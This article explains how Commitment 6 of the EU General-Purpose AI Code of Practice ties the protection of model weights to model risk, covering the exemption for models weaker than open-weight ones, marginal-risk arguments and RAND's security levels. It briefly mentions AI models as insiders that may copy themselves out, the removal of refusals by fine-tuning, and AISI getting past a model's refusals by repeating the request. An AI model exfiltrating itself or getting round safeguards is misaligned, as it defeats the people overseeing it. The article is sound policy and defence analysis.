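# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice scales security with model risk and ends it at open release

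## The EU's Code of Practice and its duty to protect model weights

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. Of the Code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of such models. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Commitment 6, one of ten in that chapter, obliges these providers to protect their models against theft, leakage and unauthorised access.

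Under Commitment 6, each company names the attackers it means to withstand, taking into account what its models can do, rather than meeting a fixed level of protection. It may stop protecting a model once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A model's weights, which the Code calls parameters, are the numbers that the model learns in training. A large model has many billions of them, stored in very large files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with the weights, a fairly short program to run them and enough computing hardware can use the model.

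Most users have no access to the weights and instead send requests to the developer's servers through an app or a programming interface (API). This gives the developer several means of control. The examples of safety mitigations in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, limiting API access to vetted users, and training the model to refuse certain requests. Filters and user checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't affect a thief running a private copy. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone who holds them can train the model further to remove the refusals. The chapter lists such "fine-tuning attacks" among the pressures that safety mitigations have to withstand.

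The developer also cannot get a stolen copy back. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the company can switch off access, but a stolen copy runs on someone else's machines and does not need to contact the company. The thief can also duplicate it, so recovering one copy gives little indication of how many others exist. Training a new model does not make the stolen one less capable. Signatories (the companies that have signed the Code) must send the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, an initial report within five days of learning of a serious breach such as the exfiltration of weights. The report informs the regulator but does not undo the loss, so protection has to prevent the theft.

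### What the AI Act itself requires

Article 55(1) of the Act places extra duties on providers whose models carry systemic risk. The binding rule on security is point (d), which, as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires them to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The clause does not define "adequate" or mention weights or theft.

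Two of the Act's recitals partly explain this duty. Recitals are the explanatory preamble of an EU law; courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. *Recital 114* makes clear that the duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or embeds it in a system or product. *Recital 115* lists the dangers to consider: accidental leakage, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" through technical, organisational and physical controls "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". The idea that security should rise with risk therefore comes from the Act's preamble, and the Code builds on it.

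### Which models and which companies

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the models. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

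That definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that Article 51(2) presumes a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

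The provider can contest the presumption under Article 52 by arguing to the Commission that its model, because of particular characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, but until it does, the threshold stays fixed while the best models improve, so a model can exceed 10^25 FLOP and still be well behind them. The exemption in Commitment 6 matters most for such models.

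The Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these rules. Publishing a model under an open-source licence relieves its provider of some of the Act's documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk, as Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition of the Code, shows. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

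### The Code's legal standing

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can cite their adherence to the Code when the AI Office asks how they comply with the Act, and the Commission promises them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Providers that don't sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, demonstrate compliance by other means.

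The Code's first stated objective is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance, "while recognising" that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. The EU legislature took a similar position a year later, when it amended the AI Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Recital 41 of the amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and states that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company gets that presumption by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following the Code gives a company good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still find that evidence insufficient.

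In practice the gap is probably narrow. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have both confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance, and the AI Office would find it awkward to fine a company for doing what the Code prescribes. But the gap matters for Commitment 6, which exempts models that are less capable than a downloadable one and sets a point at which protection may end. Article 55(1)(d) contains neither rule. A provider that uses them is relying on the Code's reading of "adequate", and a provider that has not signed cannot simply assume that the same reading covers it.

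### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July. It is therefore bound by Commitment 6 like the other signatories, but must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

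The list of signatories was once longer. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 initial signatories, and an earlier version of the European Commission's list began with Accexible, which no longer appears. The length of the list is also a poor guide to how many companies Commitment 6 constrains, because providers that neither have nor plan to build a systemic-risk model may sign the Safety and Security chapter too. Several of the smaller signatories are probably in that position.

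Meta announced before the first companies signed that it would not sign. In January 2026, the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still described Meta as the most notable company to have declined, and added that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. None of the four is on the Commission's list of signatories. The absence of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all known for publishing model weights, matters somewhat here because the exemption in Commitment 6 compares a signatory's model with any model the public can download, even if that model's developer has not signed.

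### The three paragraphs of Commitment 6

In the first paragraph, Signatories commit to an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and the physical infrastructure "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the period before release. (Recital 115 puts "if appropriate" before the same phrase; Samwald and colleagues left the qualifier out.) The purpose is to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable". Signatories must therefore limit the remaining risk rather than guarantee that no one will ever steal the model, which would be much harder. Each company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable against criteria that it has itself set and justified under Commitment 4.

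A model is entirely exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters the public can download, apparently because a thief would gain little from stealing a model that is worse than a free alternative.

The last paragraph requires signatories to keep these protections in place until the model's weights are either "publicly available for download or securely deleted", since in either case no secret weights remain to be stolen. A signatory that stops selling a model but keeps its unpublished weights on its servers must still protect them.

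### Measures 6.1 and 6.2 and Appendix 4

Two measures set out this duty in detail. Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which states the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. Measure 6.2 requires signatories to meet that goal with "appropriate" (a term the Code defines) mitigations, including those in Appendix 4. Signatories may substitute alternatives to the listed mitigations and phase in the work as model capabilities grow.

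Appendix 4 is where the technical detail is. It has five parts:

- Appendix 4.1 deals with general company security, such as multi-factor login, email filtering, rules for removable media and prompt software updates.
- Appendix 4.2 protects unreleased parameters as files, with a register of every place that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, and restricted physical access to data centres.
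- Appendix 4.3 deals with the software and staff that have legitimate access to unreleased parameters, through measures such as security reviews of the interfaces and limits on the rate of output.
- Appendix 4.4 is about insiders, and it counts AI models among them: background checks on staff stand alongside sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out.
- Appendix 4.5 is about checking that the rest works, by means that include outside reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for people who report bugs, and a team that responds to intrusions.

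Each of the 25 entries gives a result to achieve and then, after the marker "(a)", a means of achieving it. In one entry in Appendix 4.2, for instance, the result is preventing unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices, and the means is access management with alerts. A signatory may use a different means, but it must achieve the same result.

Commitment 6 covers only part of recital 115. It includes accidental leakage, though this appears only in the glossary, under "insider threats". Circumvention of safety measures, such as tricking a model into answering a forbidden question, falls mainly under Commitment 5, on safety mitigations. The recital treats algorithms, data sets and weights equally, but Appendix 4 is mostly about weights.

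### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) described the year between as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to reach the standard. The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

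These penalties are for breaches of the Act. A signatory that neglects Commitment 6 risks a fine because it may be breaching Article 55(1)(d), and a company that never signed runs the same risk if its security is inadequate. The power of recall is limited in cases of theft, since the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model but cannot enforce such an order against an unknown thief.

The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delays the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning applications in sensitive areas such as biometric identification, until December 2027 or August 2028. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* states that the regulation does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Articles 51 to 55 are unchanged, as are the articles on the Commission's powers over these models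 and on fines for their providers. New Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office further powers of inspection and penalty, but only over AI systems, the products built on models.

Only the change to Article 56(6) affects the Code. The Commission could previously give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislature has removed that power, and the Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its findings. Providers may still rely on a code that passes this assessment.

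The Commission's page still presents the Code as published in July 2025, together with its guidelines on key concepts. Those guidelines have some force because the chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to read it in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. New guidance could therefore change what Commitment 6 requires without changing its text.

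## Checking whether a model is exempt because a stronger open-weight model exists

Under the one-sentence exemption in Commitment 6, a signatory needs no Security Goal and none of the measures in Appendix 4 for a model that is "inferior" to an open-weight model. How many models qualify depends mainly on what "inferior" means. If it refers to overall capability, the Chinese company Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3 weights in summer 2026 exempted every Google and xAI model that the research group Epoch AI had scored by mid-August. If it refers to the capabilities that make a model dangerous, many of those models may still have needed protection.

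The exemption covers only Commitment 6. The provider must still assess and report the model's systemic risks, and Zacherl's edition of the Code lists "vulnerability to model exfiltration" as a possible source of such risk. So the provider must still consider theft, though it need not follow the Code's rules for preventing it.

### Which models the comparison involves

The chapter's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. In most places the word covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced version and the one with the fewest safeguards. In comparisons under Commitment 6, the word means "a single model version".

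A provider therefore has to check each version of a model separately. In July 2026, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna. Epoch AI scored them at 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Kimi K3 scores 157.3, between Terra and Luna. If the exemption depended only on ECI scores, OpenAI would have to protect Sol and Terra but not Luna.

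A provider's model is exempt only if a single open-weight model is stronger than it. The provider cannot rely on one open-weight model that is better at biology and another that is better at hacking, even though an attacker could download both.

The downloadable model must apparently carry systemic risk too, because the definition of "model" covers only models that do. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10^24. Yet Kimi K2.5 is the stronger model, at 148 points to 142. A model below the threshold can still have systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but Kimi K2.5 was about seven points behind the best closed model when it came out. So on a strict reading, Anthropic might not be able to rely on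 Kimi K2.5 to exempt Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

That result makes little sense, because Kimi K2.5 is equally useful to an attacker no matter how much computing its training took. The Code's recitals call for "purposive interpretation" focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet against theft mitigates very little when anyone can download a better model. The AI Office would probably accept the comparison. A provider that doesn't want to rely on that can look for a comparison model above the threshold.

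Such cases are likely to become more common. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the compute threshold within a few years. Most of those models would be well behind the frontier. The exemption from Commitment 6 needs no decision by the Commission, unlike a challenge to systemic-risk status under Article 52.

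### Three readings of "inferior"

A model that only matches the open-weight model is not exempt. The chapter uses the word "inferior" here, whereas elsewhere it uses "lower than or equal to" to include equal scores.

The comparison also covers only capabilities, which the Code distinguishes from propensities (a model's tendencies) and affordances (such as the tools it can use). A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping, so a fair comparison measures what each model can do once someone has worked around its refusals. Signatories already have such results for their own models, because Appendix 3 requires them to match the effort that likely misusers would put into drawing out a model's capabilities.

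On the narrowest reading, a model is inferior only if it is worse at everything. The Code lists 14 types of capability that may be sources of systemic risk, including offensive hacking, long-term planning, control of physical systems, and handling several kinds of input and output, such as images and video. A closed model that could process video would therefore not be exempt even if a text-only open model beat it at everything else. Almost no model would qualify under this reading, so the drafters probably did not intend it.

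A second possibility is that "inferior" means worse overall. This is the most natural reading and the easiest to apply, since a provider could compare two scores on an index. But an overall score can hide the ability that matters. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field. For example, if a provider fine-tuned a model to find software vulnerabilities and it got worse at mathematics and general knowledge, the model would be more useful to a criminal but also more likely to be exempt because of its lower overall score.

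The remaining option is to compare the capabilities that drive systemic risk. The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model would be exempt only if a single downloadable model were stronger in the capabilities relevant to all of these and to any other systemic risk the provider had identified. This reading fits the purpose of Commitment 6, which is to limit systemic risk. It takes more work, because the provider has to run dangerous-capability tests on somebody else's model, but the provider can download that model to test it.

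The overall and risk-based readings already lead to different results for real models. On the ECI, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro scores 149.2 and Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 146.9, so V4-Pro would exempt Sonnet 4.5 if overall capability were the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5. On that evidence, V4-Pro could not exempt Sonnet 4.5 under the risk-based reading.

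Results differ even within cyber capability. On AISI's 70 shorter tasks, which cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering, V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model than Sonnet 4.5. AISI considers the network simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A provider could cite the short tasks to claim the exemption, but to be careful it would also need to explain why the long simulation did not count.

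The risk-based reading is the best of the three, though the wording does not require it. The AI Office could settle the question by issuing guidance.

### What counts as "publicly available for download"

A model available only through an API does not count. In its rules on outside evaluators, the Code lists API access and public download as separate ways of providing a model, and an API leaves the developer in control. The exemption is also worded in the present tense, so the weights must already be public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but promised the weights for 27 July, and developers could not yet run or modify the model themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). No provider could have relied on it for an exemption during those eleven days. A provider also has to check the particular model, because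 a developer known for openness may not release every model's weights. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as downloadable but its later Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API.

A restrictive licence on the open-weight model probably makes no difference to the exemption. The Code's drafters referred to models under a "free and open-source license" in the transparency chapter but did not use that phrase in Commitment 6. Kimi K3's licence, as Forkast described it before the weights came out, requires products built on the model to display its branding once they pass 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A criminal who has downloaded the weights can ignore such terms, as well as terms that forbid harmful or commercial use.

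Some developers gate downloads by requiring users to log in and accept conditions, which makes it harder to tell whether a model is public. The model is public in the ordinary sense if anyone who accepts the conditions gets the weights automatically, but not if staff vet each applicant and turn some away.

Leaked weights are the most awkward case. A stolen model on a file-sharing network is, as a matter of fact, available for download, and the exemption contains no condition that its developer must have agreed. From a thief's point of view the source is irrelevant. But if leaks counted, one company's security failure would release its competitors from their own duties, which is an odd outcome for a commitment about preventing theft. There is also a practical obstacle: to show that its model is inferior, a provider would have to obtain and test stolen property. Relying on a competitor's leaked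 model seems unwise until the AI Office has taken a view. (When a provider's own model leaks, the question is whether its duty to protect that model has ended, which depends on a different sentence of Commitment 6.)

### A stricter comparison elsewhere in the Code

Another rule in the chapter reduces a provider's duties, though not its security duties, when its model compares well with an existing one. Under Appendix 2, a provider may treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model" for a given systemic risk. The provider may then not need outside evaluators for that risk, for example, and if the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report.

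| | Similarly safe or safer model (Appendix 2) | Open-weight exemption (Commitment 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | Lighter evaluation and reporting | No duties under Commitment 6 |
| Reference model | On the market before the Code's publication, or through a full risk assessment, with a Model Report at the AI Office | Any one downloadable model |
| Knowledge of it | Sufficient visibility into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | No requirement |
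| Tests | Benchmarks of general and of risk-specific capabilities | No requirement |
| Result | All scores no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that add no material risk | "Inferior" capabilities |
| Uncertainty | A sufficiently wide safety margin | No requirement |
| If the comparison fails later | Six months to find another reference model or comply in full | No transition period |

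The contrast arises partly because the two rules serve different purposes. Under Appendix 2, a provider argues that its model is acceptable because a similar one is, so the reference model has to be safe. Under Commitment 6, it argues that theft would add little, which can be true however dangerous the downloadable model is. That model can come from a company that never signed the Code and never assessed the model. Outside review of such models is patchy elsewhere too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly does not yet cover open-source ones.

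This does not explain why Commitment 6 has no tests and no margin for error. A provider can misjudge which of two models is more capable whether or not the other one is safe. The exemption also removes more protection while requiring less evidence.

The difference between Appendix 2 and Commitment 6 can be read two ways. The drafters required benchmarks and a safety margin in Appendix 2, so their omission from Commitment 6 may mean that a provider needs neither. But the glossary mentions the two provisions together as places where signatories compare models, and the more detailed rule is an obvious guide to the vaguer one. The second reading is safer for a provider to follow. If the AI Office asks why a company left a model unprotected, benchmark results for both models, with a margin, will be much stronger evidence than a link to a leaderboard.

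A provider that uses Appendix 2 must include a justification in its Model Report. No equivalent requirement applies to the open-weight exemption, but the AI Office may well ask why a provider relied on it. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk mitigation and to show them to the AI Office on request, and a decision not to secure a model's weights is surely one of those.

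Commitment 6 has no transition period, which puts providers at a disadvantage. If better tests show that an exempt model is more capable than the downloadable one, the duty applies again immediately, whereas under Appendix 2 the company would have six months to put things right. A company that has dismantled its protections would therefore fail to meet the duty until it rebuilt them. Improving the model creates the same problem, because each new version needs its own comparison.

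### How long a closed model stays ahead

Open-weight models keep improving, while a given version of a closed model stays the same. If the trend continues, the closed model will eventually fall behind and become exempt. If it scores g points above the best open-weight model today, and the best open-weight score rises by r points a year, open-weight models will catch up in about 12g/r months.

Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between January and May 2026, slightly more than the 7 points it found in October 2025. One can estimate r by comparing the best open-weight models from two different times. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a gain of 17.6 points in about 18 months. That is roughly 12 points a year, compared with 14 for the closed frontier. With g = 8 and r = 12, the answer is eight months.

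Past releases give a similar figure. Epoch AI's list contains ten closed models that set a new record between September 2024 and February 2026. By the end of July 2026 an open-weight model had passed every one of them, after between about four and nine months, and seven on average. GPT-5 lasted eight. (These are today's scores for old models. A provider at the time would have seen slightly different ones.)

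Epoch AI reports a shorter figure, with open models lagging by four months, and the commentary site Interconnects estimated three to five months after Kimi K3's launch. This lag is measured back from an open model to the date when a closed model first did as well. The wait for an exemption has to be measured forward from the closed model, which gives a longer time because progress comes in jumps. For example, Kimi K3 reached a level that closed models had first reached about four months earlier, with GPT-5.4 Pro, but it was also the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5.2 Pro, which had been out for more than seven months.

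The jumps also make the formula a poor basis for planning. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it scored 162.5 and the best open-weight model scored about 151, so the gap, g, was 11.5. Open models had gained about 9 points a year since DeepSeek-R1, so the formula gave 15 months, which meant September 2027. Another company then released Kimi K3, which cut the gap to about 5 points and raised the growth rate to 12 points a year. That moved the predicted date more than eight months earlier, to around the start of 2027.

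By mid-August 2026, only eight models on Epoch's list scored higher than Kimi K3, five from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. If overall capability determines whether a model is exempt, all the signatories' other models on the list were exempt.

Some of those results would have been very close. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August, scored 157.1 against Kimi K3's 157.3. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for both models run from about 155 to 160, so the 0.2-point difference may be noise. The exemption requires no safety margin, so Google could still have argued that its model was exempt from the day it launched. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index to new data. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in the May data and 154.6 in the September data. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more than developers of closed models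 do, which would make the gap look smaller than it is and exempt closed models too early. Requiring a margin of a few points would deal with most of these problems.

### How a cyber or biology score reverses the answer

Overall scores also overstate what open-weight models can do in some dangerous fields. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder reported that its cyber capabilities were far behind theirs in a UK government test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a similar view of GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model on cyber at its release, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

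AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind the closed frontier on its short tasks and just under seven months behind on the network simulations. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a lag of 6 to 7 months on a separate cyber index in October 2026, when Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 led the open models.

In a hypothetical case, a closed model scores 156 overall and 160 on cyber, while the best open-weight model scores 157 overall and 152 on cyber. Epoch puts its cyber and general scores on the same scale. If the exemption depends on overall capability, the closed model is exempt today. If cyber capability counts, its provider must protect it for about eight more months, the time open-weight models would take to close the 8-point gap at 12 points a year. Theft of the model could do the most damage during those months.

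Biology is harder to check because Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber, but not for help with biological weapons. Cyber results can't fill the gap, since AISI warns against using its tests to draw conclusions about any other capability. The provider would have to run its own biology evaluations on the downloadable model. If its closed model did better on them, the provider would still have to protect that model's weights under the risk-based reading, even if the model was far behind on everything else.

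### What a thief gains

The argument for the exemption rests on marginal risk, the harm that something adds to what people could do without it. Suppose that on some dangerous task a stolen model performs at level s and the best downloadable model performs at level o. An attacker with access to both will use the better one, so the theft adds max(0, s − o) to the attacker's capability. If the downloadable model is at least as good, the theft adds nothing, and the security budget is better spent on a model that attackers cannot already match for free.

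Criminals can get considerable capabilities for free from open-weight models. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Safeguards offer little resistance. When AISI tested open-weight models, the only refusals it describes came from DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it got past them by repeating the request a few times. A criminal with these tools has little reason to break into a data centre to steal a less capable model.

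Under the formula, the theft adds nothing only if s is no greater than o on every dangerous task. An average across tasks is not enough to establish this, because a model that is bad at law can still have a large advantage in chemistry. The exemption's rationale therefore supports the risk-based reading of "inferior", not the overall one.

A more basic problem is that Commitment 6 guards against more than copying. Appendix 4 also covers sabotage, such as an insider tampering with training data. If someone secretly alters a model that millions of people use, those people can be harmed even if a better model is available for download. The marginal-risk argument doesn't address this harm, yet the exemption removes the protection against tampering as well as theft. Stolen weights may also help an attacker find inputs that defeat the safeguards on the hosted version, which would harm the provider's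 own customers. An exemption limited to the confidentiality of the weights would have fitted the reasoning better.

Critics can also object that the exemption lets one developer lower the duty for everyone. Moonshot is not a signatory, and nobody had to approve its release. Nothing in the exemption prevents a signatory from relying on its own release either. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and the model scored 140.7 on the ECI, above OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. However, gpt-oss-120b is another model that Epoch places below the compute threshold.

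The usual reply is that once a stronger model has been openly released, protecting weaker ones cannot undo the harm, so the AI Office would be imposing costs for no benefit. This is right about theft. The exemption also affects a leading company less than the number of exempt models suggests. Commitment 6 applies before release as well as after, so a company with a stronger model in training must protect that model, probably with much of the same equipment and staff. The danger is greater at a company that has fallen behind, has no covered model for a year, and lets its security weaken before it catches up.

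People also disagree about how much harm downloadable models do. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that they help defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. The Next Web reports the opposing view of Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, that this benefit is overstated because attackers adapt faster: a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. If Papadatos is right, that is a reason to worry about open release, but only a weak reason to secure inferior models once a stronger one can be downloaded.

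The timing matters, though. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before the same capabilities circulate without safeguards. Epoch's figures for 2026 put the lag at four months overall and six to seven months on cyber. A provider that dropped its protections as soon as an open-weight model passed it overall could therefore expose its cyber capabilities to theft two or three months before an open-weight model matched them.

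## Setting the level of security and raising it as capabilities grow

A provider whose model is not exempt must decide how much security the model needs. The Code limits this choice more than it appears to, because every Security Goal has to cover insiders and a well-funded team of professional hackers. That minimum is close to the fixed level that an earlier draft required by name. Above it, the provider decides in advance which capabilities would call for stronger security and estimates when its models will have them. It must then either have the stronger security ready in time or stop before the model reaches those capabilities.

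### Adequate, acceptable, appropriate and proportionate

These four words all mean something like "enough", but each applies to a different thing.

Under Commitment 6, a provider's protection is "adequate" if, taken as a whole, it keeps the remaining risk "acceptable". That risk is acceptable if it is within the limits that the provider has justified under Commitment 4.

The glossary in Zacherl's edition of the Code defines "appropriate" measures as those "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. "Proportionate" describes how effort relates to risk. Recital (c), which cites Article 56(2)(d) of the Act, calls for closer scrutiny and more detailed documentation where the systemic risk is greater.

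A company can meet one of these standards and miss another. Encrypting stored weights and running background checks on engineers are both appropriate measures, but the protection as a whole isn't adequate if any engineer can copy the decrypted weights from a server without setting off an alert. Another company might satisfy all its own criteria only because it set them too low. Its mistake would be in how it defined acceptable risk, which better encryption would not correct.

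The glossary allows for three kinds of appropriate measure. "Best practice" is whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best approach at the time. The "state of the art" goes beyond that, to the forefront of research and technology, and a provider may also use something newer. A company could meet this definition by copying its competitors, but Recital (a) makes that harder. Under it, providers are expected to match or exceed the state of the art in many cases, except where a less advanced method is enough for systemic risk to be "conclusively ruled out". That is a demanding standard in computer security, where researchers find new vulnerabilities all the time.

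Still, a recital only guides interpretation. Measure 3.2 explicitly requires model evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", whereas Measure 6.2 requires only "appropriate" security. Best practice can therefore be enough for some models. A provider that relies on best practice for a highly capable model should expect to explain why, and Measure 10.1 requires it to keep a record of its reasons.

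### Whether cost or company size lowers the standard

The definition of "appropriate" does not mention cost. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required a proportionate measure to be suitable, necessary, and not too burdensome for what it achieved. The final glossary includes only the first two conditions. This difference is only suggestive, because the three conditions guided the drafters in writing the Code, while the glossary is meant for signatories applying it.

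Cost still matters when two measures work equally well. If two systems protect the weights to the same standard and one costs €2 million and the other €10 million, the dearer one isn't necessary. Recital (f) welcomes cheaper methods that achieve "equal or superior" security. But a provider can't choose the €2 million system if it stops only amateurs and the Security Goal includes professionals. (EU law also obliges the Commission to act proportionately when it enforces the Act, so a provider could still challenge an extreme demand.)

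Small companies get some relief, though almost all of it concerns paperwork and organisation. Under recital (h), small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, should have simplified ways to comply. They may put less detail in their Model Reports, give oversight of risk to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with evaluations. Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 contain no such concession on security. This makes sense, since a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever the size of its developer. It may be hard on a small firm with a very capable model, but the Code allows such a firm to meet the same objectives by other means that suit its organisation.

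### RAND's five levels and the drafts of the Code

The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should be able to stop a particular class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5 ("OC" for "operational capacity").

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget up to |
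|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime group or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The step from SL3 to SL4 reflects differences in attackers' powers as well as their money. A state can intercept communications and protect its spies from prosecution, which a criminal group usually can't. To reach any given level, a company also has to defend many routes at once. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the original report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

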